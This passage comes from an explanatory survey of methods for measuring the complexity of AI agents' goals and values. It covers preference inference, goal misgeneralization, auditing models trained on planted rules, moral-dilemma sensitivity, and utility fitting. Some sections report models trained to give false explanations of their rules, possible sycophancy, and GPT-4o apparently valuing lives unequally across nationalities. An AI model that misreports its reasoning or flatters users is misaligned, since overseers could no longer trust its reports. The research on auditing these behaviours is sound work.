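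The next test used Taxi, a standard environment with 500 states in which an agent picks up a passenger and drops them off. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies with rewards on 1% of states and 50 with rewards on all states, then trained a neural network to tell the two groups apart. The network put policies trained on Taxi's own reward in the dense group, although that reward is fairly sparse. They attribute this to the fact that an agent can deliver the passenger only once but can return to a randomly placed reward repeatedly. They also altered 70 to 80 of a policy's actions so that it got stuck in loops, and its score barely changed. They call the Taxi results inconclusive. The experiments took about three hours on a laptop, so the obstacle is the lack of agents whose goals are already known, not computing time.

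They also fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on maths problems. Some versions learned from every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer, others from only one or ten random tokens. A classifier trained on these models' activations correctly ranked models tuned on a second set of problems by how many tokens per answer they had learned from. So training on fewer tokens has a detectable effect on activations, but it doesn't necessarily give the model a simpler goal.

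Restricting the candidate goals makes the task much easier. Langosco and colleagues ran a related test in a small grid, where every candidate goal was a reward of 1 on a single square. The test correctly classed two policies as goal-directed, one that reached the goal wherever it was and one that kept going to the goal's old position. It classed a policy that could no longer navigate in new settings as not goal-directed. But such a test can't find a goal that needs two rewards.

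### Many planners for one policy

These methods assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that without this assumption, the reward function could be almost anything. The paper describes an agent as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into a policy, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases, but an observer sees only the policy $\pi$.

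In the corridor, every pair in this table produces "always head for A":

| Planner | Reward | Rewards to state |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead and gets as much as it can | 1 for being at A | 1 |
| Looks only at the next square | 2 for A, 1 for B | 2 |
| Looks only at the next action | 1 for each action the policy takes | 3 |
| Ignores rewards and follows the policy | None | 0 |
| Looks ahead and gets as little as it can | −1 for being at A | 1 |
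| Looks only at the next action and picks the worst | −1 for each action the policy takes | 3 |

The agents behave identically from every starting square, so we can't tell them apart by watching for longer. But describing the goal takes between zero and three rewards, depending on the planner.

Shortest total description seems like a natural criterion for choosing a pair, but it may favor the sensible pair over a degenerate one by only a few words. In a corridor of 100 squares, listing the policy's action for each square takes about 157 bits, while naming one rewarded square takes fewer than 7, plus the bits needed to describe the planner. The degenerate pairs can avoid the long list too. The third agent's reward could be "1 for whatever a far-sighted planner heading for A would do", which is the sensible description with a few words added.

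Armstrong and Mindermann's proof generalizes this trick. Any pair that yields the policy already contains a program for it, which is to run the planner on the reward. The shortest program for the policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the sensible pair. Turning that program into a degenerate pair, using either a reward of 1 for doing what the program does or a planner that ignores rewards, adds only a little more length. The degenerate pairs are always within a small constant of the shortest description, as long as the programming language can express these steps briefly. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also adds almost no length, so a person's reward function and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

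They also argue that, for people, the sensible pair is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how far each choice falls short of what the person wanted. The last digits of someone's social security number can affect what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, across cultures and even within one person from one day to the next. Behaviour alone doesn't settle these questions, so the sensible pair has to contain extra information. This argument is a conjecture supported by examples, and it would be weaker for an agent whose mistakes followed a simple pattern.

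Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Penalizing long running times fails because the planner that ignores rewards runs as fast as the policy itself. If only the reward's length counts, the empty reward is always the simplest. If the planner and reward must have similar lengths, a solution can still combine one degenerate pair for half of the states with another for the rest.

The sign reversal hardly affects a measurement of complexity, because a reward and its opposite have the same description length, though it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help the agent. The freedom to move complexity between the planner and the reward is a bigger problem for measurement, because the total length may be well defined even when the reward's share of it isn't.

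### What extra assumptions buy

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. The usual assumption in machine learning is noisy rationality, under which an agent chooses better actions exponentially more often than worse ones. This rules out the planners in the table that ignore or minimize reward, and with enough varied situations an observer can recover the reward function up to changes of scale that don't affect any choice. But consistent mistakes then look like preferences, so a chess player who falls for the same trap every week would seem to want to. A weaker form of the assumption starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to the agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call one such attempt promising.

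Another approach is to count a goal only if it is hard to achieve, as in a 2023 definition by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy that Xu and Rivera describe. Each candidate utility function's score is the length of the shortest policy that does at least as well as the observed one, minus the length of the utility function and its accompanying assumptions about the world. The best candidate is the one with the highest score. Degenerate rewards score badly. A trivial policy does well enough under a reward of zero, or under a reversed reward at which the observed policy does as badly as possible. The reward "do what the policy does" is as long as the policy, so its score is about zero. A reward for reaching cheese in a maze scores well because it is short, while a program that finds a way through arbitrary mazes is much longer. This is close to what a measure of goal complexity needs, since it gives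 the goal a length separate from the skill, but it requires a search over all possible utility functions, which no computer can complete.

Looking inside the agent can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet with a very strong hand that only one unlikely holding could beat. She may want his money and believe that she will win, or she may want to flatter him and believe from his confident play that she will lose. These exactly opposite reward functions lead to the same action. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she seems to want money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she seems to want to flatter him. But this works only if the investigator knows that a given internal quantity is an estimate of her chance of winning, which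 is hard to establish in a brain or a neural network.

### When a goal seems to grow during training

The planner problem also makes it hard to tell whether training has changed a network's goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent in Tree Gridworld, a 10×10 grid where it earns one point for every tree it chops. The grid holds at most ten trees, and new ones appear more often when more are standing. The chance of a new tree is about 26% with seven trees left, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The environment never resets, so if the agent chops every tree, the grid will probably stay empty for a long time.

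The researchers measured how strongly the agent favored chopping by placing it among different numbers of trees and comparing its score with those of a random agent (affinity 0) and one that always went for trees (affinity 1). Early in training, it chopped even when only one to three trees remained. It cleared the trees from most of the 256 copies of its training grid, then earned almost nothing for a long time. Later it learned to leave the last few trees alone. By the end of training, its affinity was near zero with one to six trees and rose sharply at seven.

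The agent's behaviour had changed from "chop trees" to "chop trees if at least seven are standing". The new rule has one more factor and needs a longer description, with about 3.3 extra bits to specify a threshold between one and ten, plus the bits for the "if". The goal may have become more complex, or it may have stayed the same while the agent became more competent. A reward of one point per tree explains both stages if the planner changes. A short-sighted agent with that goal would clear the grid, while a far-sighted one that understood regrowth would hold back.

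In the affinity test, trees grew back at once, so the trained agent gained nothing by holding back, but it did so anyway. This fits a learned habit triggered by the number of trees slightly better than it fits a calculation about future timber. The evidence is weak because the agent may not have detected that the rules had changed. A better test would be to retrain it briefly with different regrowth rates and measure how quickly the number of trees at which it starts holding back changes.

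### Measuring the whole network

Even if behaviour can't separate goal from planner, the weights might. Several methods already measure the complexity of a trained network. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) applies description length to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The description is now of the weights instead of a written rule, and the number of bits they need depends on which settings the code assigns high probability. Shaw and colleagues prove that, for some codes, the shortest total length is at most a constant above what any other code of this type could achieve as the transformer gets larger. To show this, they build weights that act as an interpreter for programs supplied as extra input, and count the program's length towards the total. They also designed a version that ordinary training methods can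 minimize in principle. On an algorithmic task, it favoured a simple hand-built solution, but standard training from random weights failed to find such a solution.

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) measures a network's complexity by compressing it. In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples and then, much later, suddenly becomes accurate on new ones. DeMoss and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 113, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Most of the detail in the weights is random residue from training, so they simplified the weight matrices and rounded the numbers as far as they could without changing the loss (the error on the training data) by more than a set amount. They then compressed the result with an ordinary file-compression program. The compressed size rose while the network memorized and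 fell as it generalized. Networks trained without any penalty on complexity stayed large and never generalized. A lookup table for a fifth of the 12,769 possible sums would take about 17,400 bits, while the rule behind them fits in one line. Detecting the rise and fall requires a good compression method. Compressing the raw weights gave an almost flat line, and rounding alone missed the pattern on some tasks.

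The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed. Many weight settings near a trained network's own work about equally well. The volume of nearby settings whose loss is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the trained network's shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\varepsilon$ decreases, where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. If $\lambda$ is 10, halving the tolerance leaves about a thousandth of the volume, so specifying a working setting takes ten more bits. A higher coefficient means a more complex network. Researchers estimate it by letting the weights wander at random near their trained values and measuring the average rise in loss.

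All these methods measure the complexity of everything the network does, including its skills and knowledge. The arithmetic transformers have no values beyond giving the right answer, so nearly all of the compressed file encodes skill. A maze-solver's file would include how to recognize walls and find paths as well as any preference for cheese, and a language model's would include grammar, geography and chemistry. Two networks with identical values could therefore compress to very different lengths, and a network with complex values could easily compress to a shorter file than a more knowledgeable one with simple values.

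One could train two networks with the same skills but different values and subtract one's compressed length from the other's. The difference would probably be far too small to detect. A 7-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per weight takes 28 billion bits, so a 1% error in its compressed length is 280 million bits, while the list of fifty moral principles in the earlier example took 5,000 bits. Small networks are more promising, and the fifteen maze-solvers that Langosco and colleagues trained would be a good place to start, because only the position of the cheese differed in training. Even there, the difference in length would partly reflect skill, because a network that seeks cheese everywhere has to find its way to more places than one that always goes to the corner.

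The local learning coefficient depends on the data used to calculate the loss, so one could measure it on moral dilemmas alone. But a model has to understand a dilemma before it can judge it, and the coefficient would include that understanding. Comparing it with the coefficient for neutral questions about the same stories might partly separate the two. No one appears to have published a measurement of this kind, or any other that gives a trained network's values a separate description length. Shaw and colleagues' 2025 objective, like the earlier compression methods, assigns one length to the network's whole function.

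## Counting the factors in language models' decisions

Counting factors is more practical than measuring the length of a network's values. The team found two or three factors using the maze regressions, but couldn't check that count because nobody knew the true number. With language models, researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to follow a rule with a known number of factors and then testing whether their methods recover it.

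### Planted rules

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma 2, a small Google language model with 2 billion parameters, to follow hidden rules. Each copy reads a description with ten named fields and answers yes or no. In one scenario it decides whether to buy a car, and the fields include brand, colour, horsepower and price. The other two scenarios are deciding whether to watch a film and deciding whether a request violates a policy.

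Each rule is a decision tree, which tests one field at a time and branches according to the result. To build a tree, the researchers picked one to four of the ten fields at random. Every path through the tree tests each chosen field once, but the order of the tests and the cut-offs for numbers can differ between branches. Each test splits the cases roughly in half, and each path ends in a random yes or no, but neither answer may cover more than 60% of cases. A two-field tree might recommend a new car only if it costs less than $50,000 and a used car only if it costs more. The researchers kept a copy only if it followed its tree in more than 95% of test cases.

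GPT-5.1, a much larger model, then served as the investigator. It received ten random cases with the copy's answers and wrote down its guess at the copy's rule, which GPT-4.1 then applied to 90 other cases. In some trials GPT-5.1 also received the output of a tool that examines the copy's internal workings. One tool calculates a gradient for each field, which measures how much the gap between the copy's scores for "yes" and "no" would change if the numbers representing that field's words changed slightly. Relevance patching, or RelP, refines the gradient by changing how the calculation passes back through the layers.

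Besides accuracy on the 90 cases, the researchers measured whether GPT-5.1 had named the right fields. If the rule uses $d$ fields and GPT-5.1 names $n$, of which $c$ are correct, the field score (usually called F1) is $2c/(n+d)$. The table shows results for copies trained to answer without explanation. Its fourth column gives the field score for naming all ten fields every time.

| Fields in the rule | Field score, examples only | Field score, examples and RelP | Field score, naming all ten | Accuracy, examples only | Accuracy, examples and RelP |
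|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 98.6% | 18.2% | 94.4% | 96.6% |
| 2 | 75.5% | 90.2% | 33.3% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 44.5% | 67.9% | 46.2% | 64.5% | 70.9% |
| 4 | 34.0% | 56.7% | 57.1% | 57.2% | 60.8% |

With one field, ten examples are nearly enough to solve the problem, so there is little need to look inside the model. With four fields, GPT-5.1 did worse from examples alone than if it had named every field. With RelP, it did only as well as naming every field would have. The accuracies in the last row are also close to the baseline of 50% to 60%.

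Much of this decline comes from the limit of ten examples. A four-field tree has sixteen endpoints, and ten random examples leave about eight of them unseen. Even an investigator who knew the whole tree except the answers at its endpoints would have to guess in about half of the cases and would score roughly 74%. RelP's accuracy advantage was largest, at about ten points, when the investigator had only three examples, and it shrank as the number of examples grew.

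The field score also doesn't show whether a method tends to count too many or too few factors, only how well it finds the relevant fields. If the rule has four fields, an investigator that names only two of them scores 67%. One that names all four along with four wrong ones gets the same score, although it has counted eight factors instead of two.

### What the planted rules calibrate

The comparison between tools is probably the most useful result for later work on values. Besides gradients, Zhong and colleagues tried the logit lens, which shows the words that each layer favours, sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many labelled features, and circuit tracing, which follows such features from input to output. None of these reliably beat the ten examples alone. In the car scenario, whether a field belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% of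 the variation in ordinary gradient scores, but no more than about 2% for the logit lens or the sparse autoencoders. Which field was being scored explained nearly half of the variation in the logit lens scores. The logit lens mostly detected that a car's colour was in the copy's input, whether or not colour affected its answer. Counting a model's moral concerns by finding representations of them could likewise include concerns that don't affect its decisions.

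Asking the model for its reasons worked only if the reasons were true. The researchers trained some copies to explain the real rule and others to cite a false rule built from entirely different fields. With the explanations, GPT-5.1 averaged 81.8% accuracy on the honest copies and 73.1% on the dishonest ones. With examples alone, it averaged 75.0% on the dishonest copies, so their explanations slightly lowered its accuracy.

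These trees also test the method used on the maze-solver. In two of the three scenarios, a logistic regression on the ten examples averaged 63.5%, while GPT-5.1 averaged 74.0% with the same examples. Ten examples are too few to fit a weight for each of ten fields, which explains some of the gap. But a weighted sum also can't express a rule like the one about new and used cars, where a high price counts against one and in favour of the other. If a model's values involve many such reversals, a regression will miss factors that matter in almost every decision.

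Planted rules are in some ways easier to find than learned values. The investigator knows that the relevant factors are among ten named fields, and the test uses only cases in which the copy follows its tree. A real moral judgment may depend on something the investigator never thought to list, and the effect may be slight. Zhong and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower limit on how hard it is to audit real models.

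That seems right for the tools that failed to read the rule from inside, but less so for the attempts to infer it from behaviour. The trees have random answers, so background knowledge is useless and can even mislead, but someone guessing why a model disapproves of a lie can start from what people generally think about lying. Real investigators can also ask thousands of carefully chosen questions. In the car scenario, an investigator could take one case and change each field in turn, as the maze team did with its editor. Changing a relevant field would reverse the answer only in some cases, so the investigator would need to repeat this from several cases, but it should still be much more informative than ten random cars.

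### Changing the context of a moral dilemma

Moral verdicts have no planted tree to check against, so researchers have to rely on changing one thing at a time. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started from 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a common moral rule, such as "do not kill" or "do not deceive". In one, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. They then made up to three changes to each dilemma, chosen because psychologists have found that similar changes affect people:

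- A consequentialist change spells out the benefits of breaking the rule. Killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.
- An emotional change describes suffering vividly, here with a recording of the hostages' terrified screams.
- A relational change makes the people affected close to the person deciding, so the hostages become "your family".

They gave each version to each of 22 models sixty times, using three wordings of the question, two orders for the options and ten repetitions of each combination. In the unchanged dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. Nearly all became more likely to break it when the context changed, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, the consequentialist change had the largest effect, followed by the emotional change and then the relational one. The models that followed the rules most consistently in the unchanged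 dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, showing each person only one version of each dilemma. The relational change moved people most, by 12.2 points, compared with 10.5 for the emotional change and 8.3 for the consequentialist one. The models' order was the reverse, but with so few dilemmas, gaps of two to four points could easily be due to chance.

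Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas also didn't always respond to context as people do. GPT-4o mini gave the same kind of verdict as the human majority in 65% of the unchanged dilemmas, and OpenHermes, a small open model, did so in 35%. Yet OpenHermes was closer to people in which dilemmas the emotional change affected, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. A count of factors would miss this difference, because two systems can respond to the same three factors in different dilemmas.

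On average, the models respond to at least three factors. Sauter and Schirmer tested only three, so they could not have found more, just as the maze team could find only factors among its eleven candidates. Sauter and Schirmer also changed only one factor at a time, so the results don't show whether family ties matter less when the benefits are clear.

The three changes also may not represent three considerations. They all push towards breaking the rule, so the results would look similar if models simply went along with any added text that favoured one option. The consequentialist and emotional versions are 10 to 12 words longer than the originals, which average 36 words. The relational versions are only about one word longer, which makes them better evidence that the content matters. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they didn't test morally irrelevant changes.

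Their steering experiment doesn't settle this either. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they averaged the difference in activations between changed and unchanged dilemmas, then added or subtracted the resulting direction. Adding it increased the effect of context, and subtracting enough of it reversed the effect. But they gave more weight in the average to dilemmas where the change had moved the model further towards breaking the rule. The direction could therefore represent a general tendency to break rules rather than a concern for family or suffering.

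### Irrelevant distractors

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested the missing kind of change, using 30 short stories and 30 images with no bearing on the dilemmas. Each set had ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant items. In one pleasant story, someone makes a sandwich and reads the newspaper. In an unpleasant one, a foul-smelling drunk grabs someone's sleeve outside a train station. They put a story before each dilemma and joined the two with the word "Later".

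Some of the dilemmas had an obviously better answer, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run rather than ignoring them. The table shows how likely four models were to choose the action that followed the moral rule.

| Model | No story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
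| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The paper's main claim is that distractors can shift moral judgments by over 30%. That figure comes only from the small Llama model, whose score falls about two-thirds as much with a neutral story. The main problem for this model seems to be having any long text before the question. Qwen3's results are better evidence that mood matters, because neutral stories left its score almost unchanged while unpleasant ones lowered it by 12 points. The score of GPT-4.1, the only large model in the group, barely changed.

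Models' judgements of other people's behaviour also shifted greatly. Without a story, Qwen3 gave an average probability of 48.5% to blaming the writer, across 250 posts about everyday conflicts. A neutral story reduced this to 22.1% and an unpleasant one to 12.4%. Images had much smaller effects than text. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably reduce the effect, but letting them reason first did.

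By the definition used so far, a story about pleasant smells counts as a factor if reading it makes a model more helpful. Someone who only wants to predict the model's behaviour should include it, but few people would conclude that the model values pleasant smells. A count of values therefore has to separate the considerations a model weighs from features that merely influence its behaviour.

It isn't always clear whether a detail is relevant to a decision. The prompt describes something that happened to "you", then asks which action "you" would take. When Shaw and colleagues let Qwen3 reason before answering, it suggested that an earlier experience with a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood and affected their decision. The model seems to have been predicting what an irritated person would do, and the roommate story is relevant to that prediction. Asking what someone ought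 to do might remove part of the effect without changing the model's values.

### Telling considerations from noise

Repeated sampling reduces the simplest kind of noise, variation between identical runs. If a model chooses each option half the time, an estimate from sixty answers has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 9. A 10-point shift in a single dilemma could therefore easily be random. Averaged over the 269 dilemmas that Sauter and Schirmer gave a consequentialist change, the standard error falls to about half a point, so they can be confident about the average shift but much less sure which dilemmas produced it.

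A bias such as favouring whichever option comes first will appear in every run, so repeating the question doesn't help. Paraphrasing the question and swapping the order of the options do. If an effect disappears when the question is reworded without changing its meaning, it probably came from the wording. Sauter and Schirmer averaged over wordings and orders for this reason.

An effect that passes both tests still needs to be compared with the effect of irrelevant text. Both moral studies drew their difficult dilemmas from the same collection, MoralChoice, which makes a comparison possible. In those dilemmas, neutral stories moved the four models by 1 to 4 points, in both directions, while the changes of context mostly moved models by 5 to 15 points in one direction. This suggests that most of the effect of context comes from its content. The comparison is rough because the studies mostly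 used different models, and because large effects of individual stories can cancel out in an average over ten stories.

A stricter test would keep the added sentence but make it irrelevant to the choice, for example by having the terrified screams come from a film playing next door. The sentence should then no longer affect a model that weighs the hostages' suffering, but should still affect one that is only swayed by upsetting words.

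### Do more values make a model less consistent?

A study of medical decisions gives some reason to doubt that inconsistency in a model's decisions is a sign of many competing values, so measuring inconsistency may not replace the search for factors. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable recommendations and a conflict between at least two of four values from medical ethics: autonomy, benefiting the patient, avoiding harm, and justice. They labelled every recommendation as promoting, violating or neutral towards each value. In one case, holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily protects the patient from harm but violates autonomy and justice.

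The researchers asked each of 12 models for a recommendation ten times per case and surveyed 25 physicians. Half of the models gave the same answer all ten times in at least three-quarters of the cases. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of the physicians' votes. A model's consistency had almost no relationship to how divided the physicians were.

The number of values involved also did not predict inconsistency. Its correlation with the models' average inconsistency was −0.13 ($p = 0.38$), whereas the shortcut requires a positive correlation. Models can apparently resolve a conflict among four values as consistently as one between two, so a model that always decides consistently may still have complex values.

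This is fairly weak evidence, though. With 50 cases, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.4 to +0.15. Each case involves only two to four values, and most models were so consistent that there was little inconsistency to predict. The counts are also uncertain. When other physicians relabelled the cases, they agreed with the original labels only 70% of the time, and most disagreements among them were about whether a value was involved at all. Errors like these push a correlation towards zero.

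Chandak and colleagues also ran the best available version of the checks for noise, using three of the models:

| What changed in the case | Share of decisions that flipped |
|---|---|
| Nothing, asked again | 3% |
| Wording, from light to complete paraphrase | Under 9% |
| The ethical content of the sentences about values | 23% |

Changing the ethical content had a much larger effect than changing the wording, so the models' decisions depend on the content. Yet about three-quarters of decisions stayed the same when that content was reversed. The medical facts may have decided those cases, or the reversal may have shifted the probability of a choice without taking it past 50%. Measuring probabilities, as Sauter and Schirmer did, would help distinguish these explanations.

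To estimate how much each value mattered, the researchers fitted a logistic regression with four weights. For 10 of the 12 models, they could reject the hypothesis that all four weights were equal. This doesn't show that the models use four values. A concern about legal risk, for example, would have no weight of its own, and the regression might attribute its effects to avoiding harm. The estimates also depend heavily on the labels. After relabelling, only six models kept the same top value, and two kept the same order for all four.

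In their written advice, the models mentioned an average of 86% of the relevant values on both sides, but they then nearly always chose the same side. The values a model mentions can therefore be a poor guide to the ones that determine its choice.

### Counting values by name

Counting the names of values is nevertheless the easiest way to survey a model's values outside a laboratory. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), who work at Anthropic, did this for the company's assistant, Claude, in *Values in the Wild*. They sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgment. Most involved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced.

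To protect privacy, another copy of Claude read the conversations. The researchers asked it to identify any values the assistant expressed or demonstrated and to summarize each in one to four words. If a user complained about their role at work and the assistant suggested reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency". Human reviewers judged the labels accurate in 98.8% of the cases they checked. The process identified 3,307 different values, with an average of four per conversation.

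The researchers then grouped similar labels in three rounds, each combining the groups from the round before. The last column of this table gives the number of bits needed to identify one item at each level if all items at that level were equally common.

| Level | Number of values | Bits to name one |
|---|---|---|
| Separate labels | 3,307 | 11.7 |
| Small groups | 266 | 8.1 |
| Larger groups | 26 | 4.7 |
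| Top-level categories | 5 | 2.3 |

The five top-level categories are practical, epistemic (concerning knowledge and truth), social, protective and personal values. The same conversations therefore support saying that Claude has five values or more than three thousand. The grouping method, k-means clustering, doesn't settle which count is right, because the researcher chooses the number of groups.

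The labels include "patient autonomy", "team autonomy" and "learner autonomy", which could be one value in three settings or three separate values. "Thoroughness" and "analytical rigor", both among the most common labels, could also be one value or two. The count of 3,307 values also depends on the method. A limit of two words per label would probably have produced fewer values, while a larger sample would have produced more. The privacy rules also removed any value that appeared in only one or a few conversations.

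"Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and "professionalism" in 22.9%, followed by "transparency", "clarity" and "thoroughness". These five labels made up nearly a quarter of all the values recorded, while three-quarters of the labels each appeared less than 0.04% of the time. The most common values also tended to vary least between tasks. So Claude seems to express a few values almost everywhere and a very long list of others only in particular contexts. The labelling may overstate how common helpfulness is, though, because Anthropic also trained the model that did the labelling to be helpful.

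Many of the rarer labels may describe the topic more than the assistant. "Historical accuracy" appeared unusually often in discussions of controversial historical events, and "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice. An assistant with one general concern for giving good advice might earn both labels. Some values also came from the user. In conversations where the user had stated a value, the assistant expressed the same value about 20% of the time when it supported what the user wanted, but only 1.2% of the time when it strongly resisted. Huang and colleagues note that this repetition could be appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear.

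A study that only observes conversations can't test whether a named value affected a response. To decide whether "patient autonomy" and "team autonomy" are one value or two, a researcher could vary each of them in a set of dilemmas. If a single weight for autonomy predicted a model's choices in hospitals and offices as well as two separate weights did, the two would count as one value. The right grouping is the coarsest one that still predicts the choices, and fitting written principles to those choices has the same aim.

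## Fitting scores to a language model's choices and testing whether they add up

Names of values are hard to count because someone has to decide which names mean the same thing. Researchers can instead leave values unnamed and infer a numerical score for each outcome from a model's choices. If the scores predict new choices, researchers can test whether the scores follow from a shorter description. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted such scores to the choices of 23 language models.

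### From choices to scores

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They showed the model two outcomes at a time, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, swapped the order of the options, and pooled all the answers into one proportion.

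To turn proportions into scores they used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome $x$ as a random draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$. Whichever outcome gets the higher draw wins, so

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Suppose a cash prize has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and a kayak has 0.2 and 0.8. The denominator is then 1, and the language model should pick the cash in $\Phi(0.8)$, or 79%, of its answers. The fitting procedure adjusts all 500 means and 500 standard deviations until the predicted proportions match the observed ones as closely as possible.

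Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the team asked about only some of them. They started with random pairs, then repeatedly added pairs whose outcomes had similar scores and few earlier comparisons. The lead author later put the total at about $2n \log n$ pairs for $n$ outcomes, or several thousand for 500 outcomes, and recalled that the scores correlated at 0.90 to 0.97 with those from asking about every pair. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied the same method to 144 scenarios, few enough to collect all 10,296 comparisons.

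### Fit, cycles and probes

The larger the language model, the better the fitted scores predicted its choices on test pairs. Larger models also answered more decisively and had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

This is a strong result, but it is easier to get because the outcomes are so varied. The list includes a kayak, an asteroid strike and a 10% fall in global poverty, so a rough sense of good and bad is enough to order most triples. Ajayi and colleagues improved or worsened options in small steps and found much less consistency in a newer model. The two findings are compatible, since a Thurstonian model also predicts near-random answers when the gap between two means is small compared with the standard deviations.

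Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the scores inside the models. They trained linear probes to predict each outcome's mean and variance from the model's activations when it processed that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the separately fitted scores, and probes on later layers did better than those on early ones. A single direction in the activations may therefore carry much of the information about how a model will rank 500 very different outcomes, which would make its values fairly simple internally.

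A direction in a large model has thousands of weights, though, and the probe has only 500 outcomes to fit, so a good fit alone is weak evidence. The convincing tests are whether the probe works for outcomes that never appeared in its training pairs and whether steering along the direction changes the model's choices.

### Answer order

Some models often answer "A" whichever outcome is listed first. Critics took this as a sign that the models' preferences are weak compared with such habits. Mazeika and colleagues argued in an appendix that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It took the money in both orders when the sum was raised to $10,000, and the car when it was lowered to $1,000. Averaging over the two orders counts "always A" as a 50–50 choice, which made the utility models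 fit better across a wide range of language models.

A fixed bonus for option A would produce the same pattern. The model would answer "A" in both orders if two outcomes' scores differed by less than the bonus, and position wouldn't matter if they differed by more. Averaging the two answers would then make a model that mildly preferred the car to $3,000 look indifferent, which could make its ranking look coarser, and so simpler, than it is. The probabilities of answering "A" and "B" might distinguish a mild preference from indifference, at least where they are available.

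### Framing and exchange rates

The criticism that did the most damage concerned the paper's most striking claim, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get such exchange rates, the team asked about saving different numbers of people, $N$, from each group, and fitted a curve to the resulting scores:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

If two groups have the same slope $a$, one person from group 2 is worth $e^{(b_2 - b_1)/a}$ people from group 1.

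A reader reran these experiments with the released code. The original questions offered two pieces of news, such as 600 Christians or 500 Muslims being saved from terminal illness, without mentioning what happened to the other group. The reader's version added that the other group dies.

| GPT-4o's exchange rates | Original wording | Other group's deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
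| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The reader argued that GPT-4o had been judging which news was better, not deciding whom to save. News that someone in the United States has survived malaria might be worse than the same news from Nigeria, because it suggests that malaria is spreading in the United States. The lead author agreed that the prompts asked about the state of the world that a piece of news implies, and said that spelling out the deaths would change that state. The author thought the malaria problem didn't apply to terminal illness, since people die of it everywhere. The author also agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said that letting them reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

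The paper's own robustness checks seem to conflict with this, but they only tested changes that kept the meaning of the question the same. Scores from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across seven languages, added typos, reworded questions, different option labels and long stretches of unrelated software logs. A correlation over many outcomes can also stay high while exchange rates change a lot, because the rates depend exponentially on the gaps between scores. A rate of 6.2 corresponds to a gap of 1.8 slopes between two groups' scores, and a rate of 1.7 to a gap of 0.5. Both gaps could be small compared with the gap between outcomes as different as an asteroid strike and a kayak.

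Nigeria, Japan and the United States kept the same order under both wordings, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the distances between scores. A measure of complexity shouldn't count digits in the scores that would change if the question were clearer.

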